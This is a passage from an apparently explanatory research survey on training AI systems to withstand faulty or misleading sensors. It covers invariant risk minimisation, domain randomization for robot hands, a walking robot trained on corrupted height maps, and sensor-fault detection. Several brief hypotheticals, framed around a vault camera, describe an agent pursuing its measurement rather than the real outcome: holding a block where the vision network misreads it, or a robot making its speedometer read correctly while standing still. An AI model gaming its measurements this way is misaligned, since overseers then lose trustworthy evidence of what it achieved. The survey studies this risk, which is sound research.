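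If the second input is rarely zero in training, it predicts with lower error than the first, so even exact IRM selects it. For instance, if it is zero 13 per cent of the time, its error is 0.461, against 0.47 for the first. In other environments the second input is almost always zero, and its error approaches 0.5, the error from always predicting zero, while the first input's error stays at 0.47. In the vault example, the second input is like an alarm whose readings are as reliable as ever but come on fewer and fewer nights.

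Toyota and Fukumizu's guarantee for exact IRM, described in the previous section, does not cover this case because it assumes that environments may change everything except one relation between the input and the label, which rules out a second stable relation. Kamath and colleagues consider a stricter rule that also requires the frequencies of the features and labels to be the same in every environment. This rule would select the first input here, but no useful predictor could satisfy it if the label frequencies changed.

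### The benchmark results

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed meant to compare methods fairly, with seven image collections and nine methods, including ERM and IRM. Domain generalization means training a model on data from several environments and testing it on a new one. For each collection, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random choices of training settings, such as the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

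Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose among the 20 trained models: accuracy on examples from the training environments that were not used for training, average accuracy on training environments held out in turn, and accuracy on the test environment. They do not consider the third a valid way to measure performance, because a designer would not have data from the test environment. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

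| Data used to choose the model | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all seven collections | IRM, all seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Held-out training environments | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with carefully chosen settings, a larger network and randomly altered training images, beat the previously published averages on the four datasets for which they report a comparison. They tried three ways of choosing the final model, and under none of them did any method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had a large advantage on coloured digits only when they used the test environment to choose the model. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments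 tends to favour models that rely on colour, because colour predicts the label well there.

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that most of these collections contain the wrong kind of variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that only the coloured digits change how a feature relates to the label. In the other collections, the environment mostly changes how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons. This is like moving the vault's camera without ever making it misleading, so it is weak evidence about whether IRM can rule out a bad measurement. The reply does not explain why IRM still needed data from the test environment to do well on the coloured digits, where the right kind of variation was present.

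Later work has superseded part of the 2020 finding. Methods that average the weights or predictions of many trained networks generally outperform ERM, according to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025). *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that several methods that match gradients between environments beat ERM on real images, although its comparison used the test environment to choose models. IRM still does worse than ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four collections, where ERM averaged 59.8 per cent and IRM 52.2. Fishr, a newer gradient-based penalty, reached 60.8. The best method listed for the same network reached 61.9, but so did ERM with a different pretrained network.

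Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of data, can make the choice of objective matter less. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a new causal method on features from a pretrained network. When that network was kept fixed, the method had the best average on three collections, with gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points. When the whole network was trained on one of these tasks, the method scored 95.0 per cent, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. The test images in that task were photographs much like those in pretraining, so there was little room for improvement.

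High scores from large pretrained models may also overstate how well they handle new environments. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of this apparent success to pretraining data that already included material like the test images (data contamination).

### Shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) applied IRM to text data with the kind of variation that most image collections lack. It used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on these numbers. The classifiers predicted whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covered, or whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance.

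For each task, the researchers introduced a shortcut in three ways. In the first, they inserted an extra word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout the text and chose it based on the label. The extra word matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the extra word. In the third, they selected texts so that the label correlated with an existing feature, such as a review's star rating. In the test environment, they reversed the correlation between each shortcut and the label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second.

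| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data where the shortcut still worked. The researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a designer would not normally have. Their results for the hidden common cause are also inconsistent. During the search for a penalty weight, ERM beat every version of IRM in all twelve such conditions, although the paper describes IRM as consistently better.

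Grunenwald and colleagues then tested shortcuts closer to real ones. They used short biographies in which the person's gender matched the usual gender of their profession 99 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other, and never in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 per cent. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, it raised accuracy from 8 to only 47 per cent, still worse than guessing.

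Actors' names in film reviews were a harder shortcut to remove. The training data linked Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. A misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy from 76 to 57 per cent. With a strong penalty, IRM's accuracy fell only from 72 to 67 per cent, but this average combines two opposite effects. Freeman's name in a negative review lowered IRM's accuracy by 15 points, because IRM still relied on that name. Sandler's name in a positive review raised its accuracy by 5 points, which means IRM had overcorrected for it.

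The results support the defenders' point about variation. When the shortcuts were equally strong in both training environments, IRM had no difference to detect and was equivalent to ERM. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe earlier language studies in which IRM helped little when researchers used natural genres as environments, but more when they built environments around a known bias. A designer may therefore have to suspect a particular shortcut before IRM can remove it.

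They also identify a weakness that matters for sensors, which respond to the outcome rather than cause it. Suppose an honest sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. If thieves rarely come and the diamond is present on 90 per cent of nights, a reading of "present" is right 99 per cent of the time. In a vault where the diamond is present on only half the nights, the same reading is right 90 per cent of the time. The sensor is the same in both vaults, but IRM would treat its reading as unstable because how likely the diamond is to be there, given the reading, depends on how often thieves come. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment. A designer could also avoid it by making thefts equally common in all training vaults.

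### From predictors to agents

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies invariance to agents. It studies environments that share hidden states and dynamics but produce different observations, as different cameras might show the same vault. Its method learns a summary of the observations that supports the same predictions in every training environment. Agents and models that used this summary generalized better to new observations than those trained without the invariance requirement.

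In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) applied IRM's constraint to actions. They looked for features on which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. Their method outperformed standard reinforcement learning on unseen versions of a linear control problem, a grid world and a task in which a robot opens doors with varying physical properties.

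In both studies the designers specified the reward, so the agents had a correct signal to learn from while the conditions changed. The agents performed better under new conditions, but this does not show that they stopped pursuing a measurement. Moving the vault camera every night does not rule out the picture as an agent's target if every view is accurate. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each observation can come from only one hidden state. This excludes the important case, in which a frozen picture looks the same whether or not the diamond is there.

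## Robot hands trained with randomized cameras

A robot hand needs far more practice than real hardware can survive, so developers train it in a simulator. Because no simulator reproduces a real camera or motor exactly, they use *domain randomization*, which means training over randomly drawn simulator settings, such as lighting, camera position or sensor noise. Unlike IRM, domain randomization has no invariance penalty. Developers pool data from all the settings, train for the best average result, and rely on the variety to make the behaviour transfer to the real robot.

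The simulator randomizes some properties once per episode and others more often. *DexMani* (2026), which trains a robot hand to rotate objects, uses a typical schedule. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly sets the object's colour, the direction of the light, and the camera's position and aim. It adds fresh noise to the joint readings at each step and changes the brightness, contrast and pixel values of each frame. Many projects also randomize friction, weights, and the delay between a command and the movement.

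If training includes enough variety, the policy should handle the real camera as one more variation, but only if that camera's settings lie inside the training ranges, a condition that *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states explicitly. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) model the simulator as a family of environments with adjustable physical parameters and prove that, under mild conditions, a policy can transfer without any real-world training data.

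### Finding objects on a table

Tobin and colleagues' object detector, mentioned in the first section, takes one camera picture and outputs an object's coordinates. For each training picture, the simulator scattered up to ten other objects on a table and gave every surface a random plain colour, gradient or chequered pattern. It also placed the camera at a random point in a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box. The pictures did not look like photographs, but the simulator could label each one with the object's exact coordinates because it had placed the object.

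The researchers then took 480 webcam pictures of eight simple shapes, using a grid on the table to measure their true positions. The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot guided by two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Keeping the camera fixed during training raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, while leaving out the pixel noise raised it only to 1.4 cm. Without other objects in the training pictures, the error in cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

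Randomization ruled out colour as a cue more thoroughly than in the coloured-digit test. The simulator chose colours without regard to which object was the target, so relying on colour did not help in ordinary training. But the camera image was never misleading, so the AI could still have learned to pursue the image rather than the outcome it showed.

### Turning a block in the hand

The detector only outputs positions, but in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained a system that acts on them. The system used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. When the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the hand received a new target. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching the target.

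The system has two networks. One estimates the block's pose (its position and orientation) from three cameras. The other, the control policy, determines how to move the joints based on the pose and the fingertip positions. In some trials, the pose came instead from a motion-capture system, which tracks small lights fixed to the block.

For the camera network, the simulator varied materials, lights and image noise, and moved each camera by up to 1.5 mm from its measured place. For the control policy, it shifted the block's reported position by an amount that stayed the same within each episode but varied between episodes, with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and added a fresh 1 mm of jitter at each step. About half the motors responded 80 milliseconds late. The simulator also briefly froze some fingertip readings, a mild form of the deliberate sensor failure in the next section.

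The team then trained policies with some of this variation left out. The table gives the number of consecutive successes on the real hand, over ten trials per policy.

| Left out of training | Source of the block's pose | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 18.8 | 13 |
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Physical variation, such as friction and weight | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
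| Delays, lost markers and similar effects | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
| All randomization | Motion capture | 1.1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 |

Removing observation noise alone hurt performance less with motion capture than with cameras. Andrychowicz and colleagues expected this, because motion capture has very little noise, while the camera network's estimates on real images were off by about 5 degrees and 9 mm. Single trials of the same policy ranged from 1 to 50 successes, so the motion-capture difference could easily be chance, and even the camera difference is not certain. The effect of removing all randomization is much clearer. However, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to learn the task with full randomization, compared with about 3 years without any.

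None of this noise affected the reward, which the simulator computed from its own exact state. The reward at each step was the decrease in the angle between the block's actual orientation and the target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Training therefore had a trusted label at every step, and the policy could not have increased its reward by hiding the block from the simulated cameras. If the reward had come from the camera network's estimate, a policy might have learned to hold the block in positions that the network misread.

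### Widening the ranges automatically

Hand-picked ranges proved fragile. When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the 2018 policy again in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, its median fell from 13 to 2. They suspect that changes to the robot and the simulator caused the drop. They replaced the hand-picked ranges with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which starts each setting at a single value and widens its range as the policy improves.

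ADR adjusts one end of one setting's range at a time. It fixes that setting, such as the cube's size, at the edge of its current range, draws the other settings at random, and records how well the policy does. After enough tests, it compares the policy's average performance with two thresholds. It moves the edge outward if the average is above the upper threshold and back in if the average is below the lower one. By the end of training, the simulated Rubik's cube varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm across, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

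To compare policies, Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of settings and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of the range for setting $i$. An increase of 1 means that a typical range has become about 2.7 times as wide. Between the first and the last policy tested on the block task, $\mathcal{H}$ rose from −0.88 to 0.39, which makes the ranges about 3.6 times as wide. The median on the real hand rose from 0.5 to 42.

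The last policy also trained far longer and on more computers, so width does not explain the whole gain. A fairer comparison is between two policies that each trained for about two weeks with otherwise identical settings. Both reached a median of 50 in simulation, but on the real hand the median was 1 with hand-picked ranges and 11.5 with ADR. Nobody had retuned the hand-picked ranges for the new hardware, a task ADR is meant to make unnecessary.

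The vision network showed the same pattern. Without randomization, its estimate of the Rubik's cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. A random guess would be off by about 126 degrees on average. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

For the Rubik's cube, a standard program computed the moves and the hand carried them out. The best policy completed a full 43-step sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six, using sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. When the face angles also had to come from the cameras, the policy reached the halfway mark in two trials and never finished.

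Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained under any of these conditions, but it completed several moves under each. This is weak evidence because the team did not count successes and failures. The glove and ties also mainly changed friction and movement, so the blanket is the test most relevant to the cameras.

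### Tracking the pose or identifying the simulator

One explanation of these results is that the policies learned to follow the object's pose and ignore whatever varied. The designers built in part of this by training the vision network to output the pose and giving the control policy no images. A change of texture could therefore affect the control policy only through a wrong pose estimate.

The other explanation is that the policy infers which simulator it is in and adapts. The control policy is a recurrent network, so it can use the internal state it carries between steps as a memory. Large and small blocks are best turned in different ways, so one fixed response to each pose has to be a compromise. According to *Context is Everything* (2022), randomization often leads to policies that compromise in this way, acting cautiously instead of adapting. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control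 with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and did better on a real robot.

Memory also helped the robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies with and without memory learned equally well in a simulator without randomization. After training with full randomization, however, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row on the real hand, compared with 3.5 for the policy without it. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its recurrent state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

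Akkaya and colleagues extended this test to four settings: the object's size, its mass, gravity, and the length of a simulation step. For each setting, they trained a small network to predict from the policy's recurrent state whether the value was above or below average. Accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode, but soon passed 80 per cent for some settings. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, it stayed between 50 and 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less to the task. The recurrent state also held more information when the training ranges were wider. After 4.8 seconds, predictions of the block's size were right 68 per cent of the time for the policy trained with the narrowest ranges and 83 per cent for the widest one tested.

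Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the policy's memory, because the policy might not use a setting in its choices even if researchers can read that setting from the memory. In simulation, the policy's first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory mid-trial, the next turn was slower again, and then the policy recovered. When they changed the physics without wiping the memory, the policy failed more often than after a wipe. They suggest that it was still making movements that suited the old physics.

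This is good evidence of adaptation to physics, but none of the four settings describes a camera. In the 2019 training, a reading of the true value $o_0$ reached the policy as

$$o = o_0 n_0 + n_1 + n_2$$

The simulator drew the scale $n_0$ and the offset $n_1$ once per episode, and the jitter $n_2$ at every step. A policy with memory can average away the jitter, but it needs a second source of information to discover the offset, such as where a fingertip touches the cube. The tests do not show whether the policies corrected for the offset.

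The two explanations are compatible, since a policy that has estimated the offset can follow the true pose more closely. A policy that adapts can keep a reading whose relation to the outcome changes and correct for the change, whereas IRM discards the reading. An agent in the vault might adapt by learning that tonight's camera reports a missing diamond one time in five, and trusting it accordingly.

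Neither explanation settles whether the policy aims for the block's actual pose or its reported pose. In the 2018 training, the fixed error in the reported orientation had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, and the tolerance was 0.4 radians. A policy that aimed only to make the reported orientation match the goal would still have brought the block close enough in almost every episode. The noise therefore favored grips that tolerate error, but it only slightly favored aiming for the actual pose over the reported one, even though the reward always depended on the actual pose.

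### Outside the randomized range

The two explanations predict different failures. A policy that tracks the pose using stable visual cues should cope with any new condition that leaves those cues intact. A policy that identifies which simulator it is in has to interpret a new condition using what it learned from the old ones, so it may choose the wrong behaviour if the new condition resembles a familiar one.

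The memory tests show some limits of adaptation. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint mid-trial, the policy's failure rate jumped, then fell as the policy adjusted. But it never did quite as well as a policy whose hand had a disabled joint from the start, which itself never fully matched one with an intact hand. One of their guesses is that the memory had already locked in some information.

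Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, found support for both explanations in simulated robot arms. Agents trained with varied visuals coped better with unfamiliar changes. When they could not sense their own joint positions, they relied on fewer and more reliable visual cues, as the pose explanation predicts. They also depended more on memory. Some failed when the simulator returned to its plain default appearance, which was simpler than anything in their training but still outside its range.

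Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a network of limited size, trained on a wide enough range of environments, has to learn a general way of adapting because it cannot store a separate solution for each one. If so, a wider range might help with the predictor in the previous section, which behaved well only near its training environments. Their results fit this idea, but the real hand is a single test environment, and the developers had designed the simulator around it.

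Recent work still keeps the real camera within the range of positions used in training. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, but varies the camera only slightly around its measured position. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) tests a robot arm with real camera positions that were unknown when the researchers generated the training data, but these also fall within the simulated range. Such tests include new views of the scene but no misleading ones.

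Camera position seems worth varying in training. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Varying the camera position and table height helped most on real robots, and varying the appearance as well helped further. Changing the background or camera position at every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by roughly another 3 to 8 per cent. When the camera moves at every frame, there is little for a model to identify from memory, so this gain probably comes from relying on more stable visual cues rather than from adaptation.

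The correct answers also still come from the simulator. In *DemoGrasp* (2025), one policy learns to grasp in simulation, and a second learns from camera images to copy the first one's successful attempts. *RoboRender* (2026) uses a video model to turn simulated recordings into photorealistic ones, and trains a robot on these together with the original simulated actions. If the video model drew an object in the wrong place, the image would be misleading but the action would still be correct. The robot would then be learning from a faulty camera and a trusted label, though the fault would be accidental.

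## A walking robot trained with faulty depth readings

Unlike the cameras that guided the robot hands, which gave noisy but never misleading pictures, the sensors on a robot that walks outdoors often give readings that are plainly wrong. A depth sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, can register tall grass as a solid obstacle, and reflections from snow or water can make it miss the ground. The most robust walking controllers before 2022 therefore used only *proprioception*, the robot's sense of its own joints, movement and contact with the ground. This made the robots slow, because they had to touch each obstacle before they could adjust their steps.

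Miki and colleagues wanted a controller that used vision to plan its steps but still worked when vision failed. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, builds a height map of the surrounding ground from laser scanners or depth cameras, and the controller reads the height at 52 points around each foot. During training, the researchers added errors to many of these heights.

### Teacher, student and simulated faults

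Training had two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning to walk at a commanded speed and direction, with penalties for behavior such as jerky movement. It received the exact height of the ground and quantities that no real robot could measure directly, such as the friction under each foot.

In the second stage, a student policy received corrupted heights and ordinary proprioception. The student controlled the simulated robot, and training compared each of its actions with the one the teacher would have chosen. The student also had to reconstruct the true heights and the teacher's other private information from its own internal state. Training minimized the sum of the two squared errors. The teacher's action and the true terrain gave the student two trusted labels at every step, neither of which depended on the corrupted map.

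At the start of each episode, the simulator chose one of three conditions for the map:

| Share of episodes | Simulated fault | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small errors | A good map in normal use |
| 30% | Large offsets that differ between feet | Soft ground, or an error in the robot's estimate of its own position |
| 10% | Large random errors at every point | Covered sensors or a failed map |

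The errors moved the measured points sideways as well as up and down. Some changed at every step, while others lasted the whole episode. The simulator also divided the ground into patches and gave each patch its own height error, so the map could be right on one patch and too high on the next, as happens where a path runs into deep snow. All these errors grew gradually during training.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the large faults matter. Suppose a foot senses the height of the ground with a typical error of 2 cm, and the map shows a surface 20 cm above the point where the foot came to rest. If the map's typical error in training was also always 2 cm, the best estimate gives the two sources equal weight and puts the ground 10 cm above the foot. If the map is wrong and there is no raised surface, that estimate is about 10 cm too high.

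Now suppose that the map's typical error was 2 cm in two thirds of the training episodes and 20 cm in the rest. A good map would so rarely disagree with the foot by 20 cm that the chance this map is good is less than one in a billion. With a bad map, the best estimate gives the map about 1 per cent of the weight and puts the ground 0.2 cm above the foot's reading. A policy trained on both kinds of episode can learn to discount the map after a single step, while one trained only on small errors learns to average the map's and the foot's readings.

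### The gate

Like the robot hand's control policy, the student is a recurrent network with a memory. A *gate* in this network controls how much of the current map reaches the part that chooses actions:

$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \sigma(g_a(b'_t)) \odot l^e_t$$

$l^e_t$ is a list of features computed from the map at time $t$, and $b'_t$ is the recurrent network's output, which depends on the map, proprioception and memory. The functions $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small learned networks. $\sigma$ turns the output of $g_a$ into numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each map feature by one of these numbers, so a value near 1 lets the feature through and a value near 0 blocks it. The policy uses the result, the *belief state* $b_t$, to choose its action.

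The gate receives no label for which of the three conditions applies. It has to learn from the two training errors when the map is worth using, and the main clue is whether the feet meet the ground where the map shows it.

### Tests with misleading terrain

The student had learned to reconstruct the terrain, so Miki and colleagues could decode its estimate of the ground from the belief state and compare it with the map. They first used a foam block, which the sensors register as solid but which gives way under a foot. As the robot prepared to step onto the block, the decoded estimate matched the map. When the foot sank, the estimate quickly dropped to the true height. It stayed there after the foot had left the ground, so the policy was relying on memory of earlier contact as well as on current contact.

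A transparent block produced the opposite error. The map showed flat ground, and the decoded estimate rose only after the robot walked into the block. In another test, the researchers covered the sensors completely and had the robot climb and descend two steps. It found the first step by touch and adjusted its estimate from there.

Foam and solid blocks gave the same readings before contact, so the policy had to treat them the same way, just as the vault's agent must with frozen and live pictures it cannot tell apart. When a foot sinks into foam, the robot gets evidence of the fault with little harm done, and it takes another step at once.

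Outdoors, the researchers tested the controller in snow, where the feet sank below the surface that the sensors reported, and in vegetation that appeared in the map as solid ground. The longest test was a hiking trail on Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of climbing over wet rock and tree roots. The robot reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with 35 on the official sign, and finished the whole route in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. Plants hanging over the robot sometimes badly distorted the map, but the robot did not fall.

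The hike is good evidence that the controller works, but weaker evidence of how it works. Blind controllers could already cross rough ground slowly, so a robot can cross it with a bad map without being very good at judging maps. The tests with the foam and the transparent block are more informative because the controller overruled a particular reading in each. The decoded estimate is a reconstruction that the policy does not act on directly, but it supports this conclusion because the robot's steps changed along with it.

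### Which faults the policy can handle

Together, the tests support the view that the policy acts on an estimate of the ground that combines vision, touch and memory. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) reports a similar result for a simulated two-legged robot, whose decoded terrain estimate removed large offsets from the height map.

Unlike the camera in the vault, the height map informs the robot about the ground but does not measure whether the robot has succeeded. The intended outcome is walking as commanded, and the student could not have reduced its training error by making the map look good. So although training ruled out assuming that the map is always accurate, it did not test whether the policy would pursue a good measurement over a good result. A closer parallel to the vault would be a robot that could make its speedometer show the commanded speed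 while standing still.

The faults in the tests also resembled those in training. Foam and snow act like the large offsets, and covered sensors like the total failure. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their training did not prepare the policy for the edge of a narrow cliff. Part of the ground there is hidden from the sensors, and the policy treats the surface as continuing, so the robot may step off before touch can correct the error.

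A policy can sometimes handle more severe versions of the faults it was trained on. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tested a walking policy with more missing and false depth points than in training. Its performance did not drop and was sometimes slightly better, perhaps because the missing points made the robot move more cautiously. With its front upper camera switched off, the robot still handled most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles.

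A robot may not need special training to handle small errors. *Learning Perceptual Locomotion on Uneven Terrains using Sparse Visual Observations* (2021) trained a policy with perfect readings, then added random height errors while the robot climbed stairs. The success rate did not change until the typical error exceeded 7 cm. Training with noise is more clearly useful against the large, consistent errors in the foam test.

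### Ignoring a sensor, and losing one

A policy can also learn to ignore a bad sensor. If the map had been useless in nearly every training episode, the student could have matched the teacher about as well by walking without vision. A misleading map would then not have affected it, but it would have been as slow as the earlier controllers. Miki and colleagues' policy still used vision, since it prepared to step onto the foam before touching it. The good maps in 60 per cent of the episodes had made vision useful for matching the teacher.

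Recent studies of robot arms show that policies can also neglect a sensor because another signal is easier to use. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) reviews evidence that policies may underuse vision when the positions of the robot's own joints already predict the right movement. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), removing the joint readings raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the height of the setup changed, and from 6 to 64 per cent when it moved horizontally. The joint readings were accurate, but the policies had used them to repeat the movements in their training data instead of looking for the object.

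*Sensor dropout* is meant to prevent such dependence by removing some sensors at random during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* to help policies cope with partial sensor failure. Which sensor is removed can matter a great deal. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on six tasks in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, but in only 2 when its vision cut out intermittently. Dropping whichever sense the policy depended on most, and adding a penalty that spread its dependence more evenly, raised the successes under the same vision loss from 2 to 15. Dropping a sense at random without that penalty made the policy fail on many tasks even when vision worked.

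A missing reading is easier to deal with than a false one, because the policy can usually tell that it is missing. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026), for example, gives its policies a separate mask showing which pixels lack a valid depth. A photograph taped over the vault's camera would produce a false image with nothing to mark it as false.

### Preparing for the worst error

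An agent can prepare for the most harmful error within some limit instead of averaging over random errors. MIT News' *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge “adversarial” inputs* describes a method called CARRL, which does this when choosing an action rather than during training. In the video game Pong, the researchers made the ball appear slightly lower than it was. CARRL considered every position the ball could be in within a set distance, worked out the worst result of each action, and chose the action whose worst result was best. With larger shifts, it won more games than standard methods.

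The method needs a limit on the error, and a large limit makes the agent too cautious. In a collision-avoidance test, CARRL steered further around another agent as the limit grew, until it acted as if the other agent could be anywhere nearby and never reached its destination. A fake picture from a vault camera has no natural limit on its error, because it can be wrong about the only thing that matters.

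### When noise in training does harm

Training under noise can also make an agent less skilled. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and tested them on noisy versions. In several cases, agents trained without noise did better on the noisy game than agents trained on it. The name comes from a comparison with tennis, which a beginner may learn faster indoors than in the wind. Zewe (2025) brought the result to a wider audience in *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*.

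The researchers added noise to the dynamics of the game. They added random numbers to the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. A ghost in Pac-Man could then occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. The agents still saw the board accurately, so the result is not direct evidence against training with faulty sensors.

It is also limited as evidence about robots. Most of the agents learned a table of values for states and actions, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning. Agents trained with noise tended to do better than agents trained without it when the two groups had tried different combinations of state and action, so training without noise seems to work only if it covers what the noisy game requires. OpenAI's robot hand did far worse when its training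 left out physical variation.

The quadruped's training gets some of the benefit of both approaches. The teacher learned to walk with perfect information about the terrain. Only the student had to use a corrupted map, and the errors in that map started small. If noise makes a skill harder to learn, it makes sense to teach the skill separately from judging sensors, although Bono and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

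### Faults outside the training list

Developers still mostly write the list of faults by hand. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) adds a fixed offset, an error proportional to the reading, and random jitter to its foot sensors' readings. *QuadKAN* (2025) sets between 3 and 30 pixels in each depth image to the maximum range of 10 metres, to imitate missing measurements. NVIDIA's *Point Cloud Perturbations* describes moving points at random, cutting holes in the data and adding false objects.

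Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, argue that no list can be complete and call it infeasible to anticipate every unfamiliar condition. Their alternative detects faults while the agent is running. The agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. Surprise is the gap between what the model expected and what it infers after seeing the new readings:

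$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here, $h_t$ is the agent's memory, $x_t$ is its current readings and $z_t$ is its summary of the current situation. The distribution $p$ is the prediction made without the new readings, $q$ is the estimate made with them, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a subset of its sensors that gives less surprise and acts only on those. Training includes sensor dropout so that the model can work when some sensors are missing.

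Zollicoffer and colleagues compared this with other methods in a driving simulator where up to five sensors failed. According to the appendix of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, an agent trained with random pixel noise performed better under moderate pixel noise, but still got noticeably worse as failures increased. An agent trained with sensor dropout was still sensitive to glare and delayed images. Rejecting sensors with surprising readings gave the best results overall, although delayed images reduced every agent's score.

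At least one sensor always worked in these tests. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of a fault. A photograph of the diamond placed over the vault's camera may cause no surprise, because it shows what the agent expects to see. A real theft would be surprising, so an agent that rejected surprising readings might switch off the only camera that showed it.

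## Game agents and adversarially chosen levels

Developers who list the faults by hand can miss the one condition that would expose a wrong goal. Researchers have used game-playing agents to study how rare that condition can be before training stops correcting the goal, and to test algorithms that search for it. Games suit this work because the program places every object and always computes the correct reward.

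### The coin at the end of the level

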